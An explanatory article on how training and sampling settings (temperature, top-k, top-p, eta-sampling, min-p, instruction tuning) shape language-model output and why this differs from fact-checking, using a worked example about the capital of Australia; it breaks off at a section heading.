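# How training and sampling settings shape what language models say, and how that differs from fact-checking

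## From scores to text: where a model's output can be changed

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers shape what the models produce with further training, which changes how likely each continuation is, and with sampling settings such as temperature, which change how the program picks one. Fact-checking, by contrast, compares a finished statement with evidence about the world. People easily confuse shaping a model's output with checking it, because either can replace a wrong answer with a right one.

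The idea of text as a chain of random choices dates from the 1940s. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, Shannon (1948) built imitation English by choosing each word at random, weighted by how often it follows the previous word in real English. One stretch reads "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is passably grammatical but meaningless. Shannon was studying how to transmit messages efficiently, and he set their meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A present-day model also chooses each next item from a list of probabilities, but it takes account of thousands of preceding words instead of one.

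### Tokens, logits and the softmax

The items on the list are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and keeps merging the pair that most often occurs side by side, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. The full set of tokens available to a model is its vocabulary, and the size of the vocabulary is a design choice. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) built 81 tokenizers with vocabularies from 256 tokens to just over a million. The experiment in *One Byte, One Token* (2026) took Qwen3.8-27B, which has a vocabulary of 248,077 tokens, and continued its training with a vocabulary of only 384 symbols.

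The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It first converts the text so far, the context, into a list of numbers, then compares that list with another that it stores for each token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, gives a small example from customer service. The pair (1.0, 0.5) represents the context, and (2.0, 1.0) represents the token for looking up an order. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives the token's logit, 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Real models use lists with thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The token's list stays fixed once training ends, while the context's list changes with every added word, so the same token can score high after one phrase and low after another.

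Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to any particular total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and n is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a model has to continue the words "The capital of Australia is", each city name is a single token, and only four cities are candidates. The logits below are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

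| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2.0 | 7.39 | 51% |
| Canberra | 1.6 | 4.95 | 34% |
| Melbourne | 0.5 | 1.65 | 11% |
| Perth | −1.0 | 0.37 | 3% |

The exponentials add up to 14.36, so Sydney's probability is 7.39 divided by 14.36, or 51%. (The percentages sum to 99 because of rounding.) The most probable token is false, since the capital of Australia is Canberra. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 10 to all four wouldn't change any of the probabilities. Sydney's logit is 0.4 higher than Canberra's, which makes Sydney about one and a half times as likely. Raising Canberra's logit by 0.5 would reverse their order.

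The program still has to pick a token. The simplest method is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generate a random number. Sydney occupies the line from 0 to 0.51, Canberra from 0.51 to 0.86, Melbourne from 0.86 to 0.97, and Perth the rest. A random number of 0.30 yields Sydney, and 0.70 yields Canberra. Over many runs, the imagined model would give a false answer about two times in three. All the runs use the same logits, so those that end in Canberra draw on no better information than the others. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the scoring involves no chance when hardware and software conditions are held constant. The randomness comes from the draw, and reusing the same random numbers under the same conditions produces the same text.

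### The probability of a whole answer

After the draw, the program appends the chosen token to the context and the model scores the whole vocabulary afresh. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product, in which each factor takes the earlier tokens as given:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If the imagined model gives a full stop a probability of 0.9 after "Canberra", the two-token answer "Canberra." has a probability of 0.34 × 0.9, or about 31%. These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. A hundred-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. There are also too many possible answers to list. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The model produces one next-token distribution at a time, and the probabilities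 of whole answers follow from the product rule rather than being stored in a table. "Output distribution" can refer either to the probabilities of the next token or to those of whole answers, and the two can behave quite differently.

An early token also affects every token after it. Once a model has written "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, it is likely to continue with something like "the country's largest city", which is true but makes the false answer seem better supported.

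A claim also has no single probability. "Canberra.", "Canberra, of course" and "It's Canberra" assert the same thing, but they are different strings with different probabilities. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that for free-form answers, the total probability of all such strings can't be computed. Multiple-choice questions are easier because only the listed options count. For these, they split the improbability of a correct answer into three parts, which are the improbability of replying with any listed option, of choosing the right one, and ofSpelling it out in those particular tokens. Accuracy depends only on the choice among the options. A low probability for a correct sentence may therefore reflect unusual wording and have little to do with the facts.

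Entropy expresses in one number how spread out a distribution is. For each outcome, one multiplies its probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability; the entropy is the sum of these products with the sign reversed, and its unit is the bit. For the Australian example:

- Sydney: 0.515 × 0.96 = 0.49
- Canberra: 0.345 × 1.54 = 0.53
- Melbourne: 0.115 × 3.12 = 0.36
- Perth: 0.026 × 5.29 = 0.14

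The total is about 1.52 bits. Entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes, if the four cities were equally likely, and zero if one city had all the probability. It depends only on the probabilities, not on which city has each one. If Sydney and Canberra swapped logits, the top candidate would be correct, but the entropy would still be 1.52 bits. A model that put all its probability on Sydney would have an entropy of zero and always be wrong.

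### What a base model learns

The model computes logits using its weights, billions of adjustable numbers set during training. A base model has so far been trained only to predict text. The training program feeds it passages from a vast collection of documents and, at each position, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over the whole collection.

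Suppose a training passage continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". The imagined model gave that token 34%, so its loss is 1.06 (in natural logarithms), and the correction raises Canberra's logit and lowers the other three. Now suppose the next passage comes from a careless quiz page and continues with "Sydney". The loss is 0.66, and the correction raises Sydney's logit and lowers the others, including Canberra's. The loss formula doesn't take into account which page was right. If 60% of the passages with that opening named Sydney, the distribution with the lowest possible loss would give Sydney 60%.

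Aboulalaâ (2026) argues more generally in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that no part of the training objective refers to the world, and that a high probability marks a string as "typical, not correct". Logarithmic loss pushes a model towards calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right, but only for predictions of the next token. Sydney's 51%, for example, is an estimate of how often a word follows a phrase. Good calibration on tokens therefore guarantees nothing about whether the resulting assertion is true.

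Aboulalaâ also connects the loss to hallucination, the production of fluent statements that are false or lack support. The loss grows without limit as the model's probability for a passage in the training documents approaches zero, but it doesn't directly penalize giving probability to passages that don't appear there. It does so indirectly, because probabilities sum to one, and giving more to unseen sentences leaves less for those in the training documents. But a model that could write only sentences from its training documents would be useless, and the indirect penalty applies to new true sentences as well as new false ones.

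Shanahan (2022) makes an earlier, philosophical version of the argument in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He compares three prompts: "The first person to walk on the Moon was", "Twinkle twinkle", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. The first answer depends on a physical event, the second only on the rhyme's wording, and the third on the plot of a novel. To a reader these are very different relations to truth, but the model performs the same operation each time, generating words that are likely to follow. Shanahan concludes that a bare language model does not believe or know anything in the human sense, though he accepts that it encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a harder line, arguing that larger models merely refine their probability estimates,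 which makes them more fluent and coherent.

Much of what people write about Australia is true, so a model must store a good deal about Australia to predict that writing well. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of this knowledge a model's weights hold. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without access to outside sources. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, with two phrasings in each direction (where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band first played at that club). Within the Gemma 3 family, the largest model had stored more of the facts than the smallest, a gain that fluency alone does not explain. The share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% in the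 smallest model, with one billion parameters, to 23% in the largest, with 27 billion.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly and still missed 11–12% when they could write out intermediate reasoning first. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most popular ones, but it could directly recall only 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded, against 85% of the popular ones. Questions in the reverse direction were also harder to answer, although most models did at least as well on them as on direct questions when they could choose from a multiple-choice list. Wikipedia is a favourable test because developers are likely to include it in training, and the models tested were finished assistants, not base models. Even so, the results suggest that when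 a strong model answers wrongly, it has often failed to retrieve a fact that its weights contain.

Shanahan's distinction still holds, because storing a fact is different from checking it. But the practical situation is less bleak than the slogan "it only predicts words" implies. The imagined model might well put Canberra far ahead after a sentence about Parliament House, even though the same weights put Sydney first after the bare question. A method that only shifts probabilities can therefore produce more true answers without consulting any evidence, if it shifts them in the right direction.

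### Three places to intervene

Training changes the weights, which changes the scores (logits) the model gives to possible next tokens, so "Canberra" might score higher than "Sydney" before any token is drawn. Sampling settings change how a token is drawn without changing the weights. For instance, they can exclude "Perth" from the options. Fact-checking happens after the text is generated and compares the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with a source outside the weights, such as an atlas.

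Training and sampling settings are both forms of upstream shaping because they act on the probabilities or on the draw, before there is a statement to test. Comparing a statement with the atlas is an output check. Many commercial assistants combine training, sampling settings and output checks behind a single chat window, which makes it hard for a user to tell which of them produced a correct answer. Shanahan distinguishes the model from the larger system around it. He argues that a system that consults Wikipedia has access to a standard outside itself, while the language model within it remains a sequence predictor.

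## Temperature, top-k and top-p, from 2018 to now

The simplest way to turn probabilities into text is greedy decoding, which involves no chance: the program takes the most probable token at every step. This does not always produce the most probable text. In the Australian example, the imagined model gave "Sydney" 51% and "Canberra" 34%, and the complete answer "Canberra." had a probability of about 31%. Suppose the model gave a full stop only 50% after "Sydney", because many texts go on to mention the harbour. "Sydney." would then have a probability of about 26%, less than "Canberra.", but greedy decoding would still choose "Sydney" because it was the more probable first token.

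Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several unfinished texts, perhaps 16, instead of one. At each step the program extends each one with every possible token, then keeps the 16 results with the highest total probability. Even a beam of two would find "Canberra." here. Beam search works fairly well in machine translation, where the source sentence leaves little freedom about what comes next, but badly in stories and other open-ended writing.

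### Why the likeliest text reads badly

For *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained story-writing models at Facebook on about 300,000 stories from a Reddit forum. Beam search produced short, generic stories full of stock phrases from the training data. Sampling from the whole distribution occasionally picked a very unlikely word, and the models had not been trained to continue from such mistakes. The researchers compromised with top-k sampling, drawing each word from only the ten most probable (k = 10) in a vocabulary of about 105,000. They also tuned a temperature for each model.

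A year later, OpenAI's GPT-2 attracted attention with a fluent made-up news story about unicorns in the Andes, written with top-k sampling. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the same opening but used beam search, and the text soon got stuck repeating the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico. When they sampled from the whole distribution, the text turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and then drifted into gibberish.

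To measure the difference, they had GPT-2 continue the openings of web documents, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely options. They also counted passages that ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row. A third measure, HUSE, combines the model's probabilities with human ratings of how typical a passage seems. A higher score means that machine text is harder to tell from human text.

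| Method | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 texts | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Whole distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k of 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k of 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
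| Top-p of 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding and beam search succeed at finding text with a high probability, but that text is much more probable than what people write. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, and so keep choosing words to which a model gives a somewhat lower probability. They also found a feedback loop in which the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it occurs. Greedy decoding can't leave such a loop because it always takes the most probable token. The researchers doubted that larger models trained in the same way would fix this.

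Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, came closest to human writing overall, though its lead over top-k with k set to 640 was small. Both methods cut off improbable tokens. Such methods at first scored nearly zero on HUSE, even though people liked the results, because they give most tokens a probability of exactly zero. To get usable scores, Holtzman and colleagues mixed a tenth of the original distribution back in, so the rated text differed slightly from what either method normally produces.

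None of the measures tests whether the text is true. In a passage about stranded whales, GPT-2 with top-p sampling seemed to confuse whales with birds, then wrote fluently about the birds.

### What each setting does

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)]

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower values widen the gaps between logits and concentrate probability on the leading tokens, while higher values flatten the distribution. A temperature of T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1, Sydney is 1.49 times as likely as Canberra. A temperature of 0.5 squares that ratio, to 2.23, and a temperature of 2 takes its square root, 1.22. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs decode greedily instead.

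Top-k sorts the tokens by probability and keeps only the first k. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, differs only in where it cuts. It keeps tokens from the top of the sorted list until their total probability reaches p. With a top-p of 0.8, Sydney's 51% isn't enough, but Sydney and Canberra together have 86%, so top-p keeps only those two.

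| Setting | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut | 51% | 34% | 11% | 3% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 40% | 33% | 19% | 9% |
| Top-k of 2 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Canberra, the correct answer, is most likely with a top-k of 2 or a top-p of 0.8, because these settings remove two wrong cities and divide their probability between Sydney and Canberra. Lowering or raising the temperature makes Canberra less likely, and a top-p of 0.5 excludes it. No setting makes Canberra more likely than Sydney, because temperature, top-k and top-p all preserve the order of the tokens they keep. Temperature also works on one token at a time, so lowering it is not the same as favouring the most likely complete answers.

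Top-p has an advantage over top-k when the distribution changes shape from one step to the next. Thousands of words could reasonably follow "The", so a small k makes the text bland, but very few could follow "The capital of Australia is", so a large k allows nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues found that the group of tokens holding most of the probability usually ranges from a single token to about a thousand. A fixed k is therefore often too small or too large, while top-p adjusts the number of candidate tokens at every step.

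When a program combines temperature with top-p, the order matters. The usual order is temperature first. Take a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.8. Heating leaves Sydney and Canberra with only 72% between them, so Melbourne also gets in and ends up with a 21% chance. If the program instead made the cut first, Melbourne would be out before the heating began, and the result would be 55% Sydney and 45% Canberra. Two programs with identical settings can thus behave differently. Top-k doesn't have this problem, since temperature never changes which tokens are in the top k. (Some commercial interfaces no longer let users change these settings at all.)

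### Cutting off the unreliable tail

The tail of a distribution consists of the many thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability, but these probabilities add up. If tokens that make no sense had a combined probability of 2% at every step, a 200-token passage would have less than a 2% chance of avoiding them all.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, traced the tail to the way models learn. A model can't know exactly which tokens are impossible in every context, and the loss for wrongly ruling one out has no limit, so training pushes it to hedge by giving a little probability to everything. They describe the result as a mixture:

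model's distribution = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × smoothing distribution

Here λ is fairly close to 1, and the smoothing distribution spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. Smoothing is sensible for predicting other people's text but harmful for writing. On this view, top-k and top-p are attempts to undo the smoothing by keeping only the tokens that could really come next.

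They demonstrated the harm with a much older kind of model, which counts how often each word follows each sequence of four words. Its text was coherent over short stretches without smoothing, but with smoothing, a medical passage turned into a string of unrelated words, including "uncle", "Gareth" and "prostate". One draw from the tail was enough to start this, because it created a sequence that had never occurred in the training data. The model then had no counts for what should follow and could draw only from the smoothing.

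In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has a true probability above zero. They also devised a way to identify some of these tokens without a threshold.

"True" here refers only to how people write. Some people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so "Sydney" has a true probability above zero and belongs among the tokens to keep. The theorem therefore helps exclude gibberish but not common mistakes.

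Hewitt and colleagues also showed that top-p can cut too much. After the word "Donald", a version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 96%, so a top-p of 0.95 excluded every other continuation. After "My name", the word "is" had 96%, so the same setting excluded "was", which would also make sense. In general, top-p can discard a token with a probability of nearly 1 − p. That might be 4 or 5%, which is high for one token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

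Their alternative, eta-sampling, discards tokens below a threshold that depends on entropy:

threshold = the smaller of ε and √ε × exp(−h)

Here h is the entropy, measured with natural logarithms, and ε is a small number such as 0.0009. For fairly concentrated distributions the threshold is ε, which would keep all four Australian cities. With that ε, the threshold begins to fall once the distribution is more spread out than a choice among about 33 equally likely tokens. After "The", where thousands of words are plausible but each is improbable, the lower threshold keeps far more of them. Human judges found long documents from eta-sampling more plausible than those from earlier methods.

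### Min-p and the dispute over its evidence

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a simpler rule, min-p, meant especially for high temperatures. The program multiplies the probability of the top token by a fixed fraction, usually between 0.05 and 0.1, and discards every token with a probability below the result. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold in the Australian example is 5.1%, which excludes only Perth. If the program first applies a temperature of 2, Perth rises to 9% and the threshold falls to 4%, so Perth stays.

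In one example from the min-p paper, a model predicts the next word in a sentence saying that rainbows result from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3%. Raising the temperature to 3 reduced this to 34.4% and made many poor candidates more likely. Top-p still allowed "water" and "moisture", whereas min-p kept only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight" (19.1%).

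In tests on Mistral 7B, a small open model, min-p scored much higher than top-p on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, when the temperature was 2. Min-p scored 26.3% and top-p scored 6.5%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Min-p had preserved the model's ability to name one of the options, but not necessarily its knowledge. At the more ordinary temperature of 0.7, the two methods were almost level, with min-p at 29.2% and top-p at 29.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, top-p was slightly ahead at 0.7, and both methods did worse as the temperature rose.

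The min-p paper had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then re-examined its evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and rejected all the main lines of it. People had rated text from min-p, top-p and unrestricted sampling, but the min-p paper left out the ratings for unrestricted sampling, a third of the data. It also combined all conditions in a single statistical test. Some of those conditions used a top-p of 0.1, which leaves very few tokens to choose from and lowered top-p's average.

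Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with the two other methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study. They changed the text, the settings and the scoring, and applied temperature before removing unlikely tokens instead of after. Min-p scored best under some conditions, but only where all the methods scored worse than they did at lower temperatures.

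For GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine models, in base and tuned versions, at 31 temperatures and with six values for each sampling method's own setting. When they gave every method the same number of attempts to find its best combination of settings, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. They found weak evidence that min-p helps at high temperatures, and said new evidence could change their conclusions. The original paper had also stated that more than 54,000 GitHub projects used min-p, but its authors withdrew that figure after Schaeffer and colleagues questioned it.

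The two sides disagree partly about what makes a comparison fair. In a later version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing methods at the same temperature, because users often pick a temperature and stick to it. Min-p may well help someone committed to a temperature of 2, but someone who can choose any temperature to get the best text has little reason to expect an improvement. Separate work supports the second point. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) compared several sampling methods on mathematics problems and found that they all offered about the same trade-off between accuracy and variety.

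### Temperature zero and factual accuracy

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer more likely, whether or not it is correct. Users and developers often set the temperature to zero when they want facts, but in the Australian example greedy decoding then gives the wrong answer, "Sydney", every time. If Canberra instead had a logit of 2.0 and Sydney 1.6, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the chance of a correct answer from 51% to 67%, and greedy decoding would raise it to 100%.

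Over many questions, the benefit of cooling depends on how often the leading answer is right. Suppose a model gives these same four probabilities on ten questions, and the correct answer is always either first or second. If it is first on six questions, greedy decoding gets six right, while sampling at a temperature of 1 gets about 4.5 right on average. If it is first on only three, greedy decoding gets three right and sampling gets about four. The two methods break even when the leading answer is right on just over four questions in ten. A model that is well calibrated about facts would be above that point, because its leading answer would be right 51% of the time. Cooling lowers accuracy on questions where a misconception is more common in the training data than the truth.

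Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, engineers at an air-conditioning manufacturer, make the same point about industrial use in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026). They argue that low temperature makes answers more repeatable but can't supply knowledge the model lacks or correct what it has learned wrongly. They give this as a reason for choosing other methods, but did not test it.

Several experiments have varied the temperature directly. The largest, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, processing 172 billion tokens. The models answered questions about documents placed in their context. Roig, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so a program could score the answers without a human or another model as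 judge. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

A model with high overall accuracy can still fabricate often. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, correctly answered 90% of the questions that required finding a fact in a single document, but invented answers to 53% of the questions about things that didn't exist. Roig therefore reported the effect of temperature on each measure separately, over 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 combinations and the least fabrication in 42.

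Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, since one of the three higher settings came out best in the other 48 combinations. This argument is weak because it pools three settings against one. If temperature made no difference, zero would be best about a quarter of the time, or in 22 or 23 combinations. It was best in nearly twice as many, while the three higher settings were best in 16 each on average. The results show that zero isn't always best, but they give no good reason to think that raising the temperature makes a model less likely to fabricate information the documents lack.

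The differences were also small. With documents totalling 32,000 tokens, the typical gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models was 72 points, so choosing a better model matters far more than adjusting the temperature.

Roig found a larger effect on looping. Given 128,000 or more tokens of documents, models were much more likely to keep generating text until they hit the length limit at temperature zero than at temperature 1, and in the most extreme case 48 times as likely. At 32,000 tokens this hardly ever happened. The repetition that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2 therefore still occurs in much larger models, although it now takes a far longer context to trigger it.

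Roig's models were given the relevant facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested recall from the weights alone, with 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which sources give as 26 or 27 August 1910, and a complete answer had to include both dates. Four open-weight models answered all the questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, well within chance.

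The share of failed answers, which were wrong or contained neither account, was lower at temperature zero for three of the models and higher for the fourth. The largest difference was 1.4 points, and Pan and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. Their questions also reward mentioning two accounts, so the results may not carry over to questions with a single right answer. They kept the other sampling settings fixed, and the usual settings for three of the four models include a top-k of 20 or 64, which would have removed the tail at both temperatures.

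Temperature may matter more for base models. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave 240 short arithmetic problems to three small or older models, without top-k or top-p. The base model's accuracy fell from 5.8% with greedy decoding to 3.8% at a temperature of 1. The other two models had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further on example instructions paired with good answers. Their accuracy barely changed, staying at about 30% for one and about 12% for the other. A likely explanation is that tuning concentrates probability on fewer answers, which would also weaken temperature's effect on variety. But the experiment can't establish this, because it included only one base model, which got almost everything wrong.

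An even smaller experiment points the other way. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements. Without safeguards, it introduced an average of 2.48 detectable errors per résumé at temperature zero and 1.72 at 0.7. Most were references to cloud-computing services the supposed applicant had never used. The first figure has a margin of error of ±1.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

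Average accuracy over whole answers can hide where sampling causes errors. Troshin and colleagues examined 100 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had solved with greedy decoding. For each whole number in a solution, they measured how much accuracy dropped if the model sampled that one token and then continued greedily. In a problem about sports equipment, writing 30 instead of 20 for one item led to a final total of 105 instead of 115. Sampling some of the numbers lowered accuracy sharply. Because greedy decoding had already solved every problem, sampling could not have improved any of the answers, so the experiment shows where sampling causes errors but not whether it lowers accuracy overall.

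They then trained a small classifier to recognise the sensitive positions from the model's internal numbers, so that the program could decode greedily there and sample everywhere else. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than min-p, especially at high temperatures. They made the training examples by comparing final answers with known solutions. In use, the classifier has no access to those solutions, so it affects how tokens are chosen without checking whether the new answer is correct.

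### An early attempt to sample for accuracy

Nayeon Lee and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this idea in 2022, in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They compared generated text with Wikipedia and found that greedy decoding made fewer factual errors than top-p but repeated itself more. They suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence, when the earlier words often leave only one correct name or date, than at the start, when many subjects are possible.

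Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers the top-p threshold with each token and resets it at the start of the next sentence:

threshold at token t = the larger of a fixed minimum and p × λ^(t−1)

With p and λ both at 0.9 and a minimum of 0.3, the threshold starts at 0.9, drops to 0.59 by the fifth token and reaches the minimum at the twelfth. Lowering the threshold this way reduced factual errors compared with ordinary top-p and avoided much of the repetition of greedy decoding.

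The method sets its threshold by a word's position in the sentence and doesn't use any information about whether a particular name is right. If the imagined model wrote a long sentence ending with the capital of Australia, the threshold would fall below Sydney's 51% before the last word, so the program would write "Sydney" every time. Lee and colleagues used Wikipedia to measure the errors, but the sampling method didn't use it.

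### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Greedy decoding often produces different text from the same prompt, even though it has no random draw. Roig ran one model, Qwen3 235B, at temperature zero on two servers with the same type of chip. Its fabrication rate was 24.0% on one and 21.6% on the other, which he attributes to variation between runs. That gap is about as large as many of the temperature effects he was measuring. Grover assumed that greedy decoding is repeatable and ran it only once, so he couldn't have detected such variation.

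The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Computing a logit involves a vast number of additions, and chips divide them up in different ways.

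Rounding alone doesn't explain why the same server would give different answers, because it could round the same way each time. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained the rest in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions, and therefore the last digits of the logits. A user can't control how many other people are sending requests at that moment, so the effect looks random.

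Such tiny changes usually make no difference. Sydney's lead of 0.4 over Canberra is far too large for rounding to reverse. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and every later token then follows from a different context. He and colleagues sent a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

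After they rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. Identical answers make experiments easier to reproduce and faults easier to trace, though the new software runs somewhat slower. The change does not affect accuracy, so the imagined model running on this software would name Sydney as the capital of Australia in all 1,000 answers.

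## Instruction tuning, from 2021: teaching a model to answer

A base model often responds to a question with more questions. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives an example in which a base model continues "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. That is a reasonable prediction, since questions on the web often come in lists. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models also tend to repeat the question, add background instead of answering, or give an answer that is hard to use. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that base models often treat a request for a story as a short passage to finish.

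Sampling settings are little help here. If the most likely continuation of a question is another question, lowering the temperature makes that continuation even more likely. Instruction tuning changes the base model's probabilities by training it further on instructions paired with good answers.

### The loss and the chat template

The loss is almost the same as for a base model. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, write it as a sum over all the tokens in a pair:

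loss = −Σ δᵢ × log P(token i | all earlier tokens)

Here δᵢ is 1 if token i belongs to the answer and 0 if it belongs to the instruction. The probability of every answer token still depends on the instruction, but training doesn't teach the model to write users' questions.

Suppose that after "What is the capital of Australia?" the imagined model gives 90% of the probability to tokens that open another question or some other text. It splits the remaining 10% among the four cities in the same proportions as before, so Sydney has 5.1% and Canberra 3.4%. If the reference answer is "Canberra", the loss on that token is 3.37. Moving all the probability from the other openings to the cities, without changing their proportions, would raise Canberra to 34% and cut the loss to 1.06. Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning to answer at all, and the model would still write "Sydney" about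 half the time. To reduce the loss further, training has to move probability from Sydney to Canberra. (As with a base model, a wrong reference answer would push it the other way.)

The chat template is the fixed format in which the program presents a conversation to the model. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and whether it comes from the user, the assistant or the system. System messages give standing instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. After the user's message, the program adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The program stops when it draws the token that ends the turn. That token has a probability like any other. Tuning also teaches the model when to stop, because the answers in the training pairs end with that token.

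A base model handles these markers poorly. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given prompts in the chat format. In an exercise in the RLHF Book, a small base model at first rambles and garbles the markers, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and then stops.

### FLAN and unseen tasks

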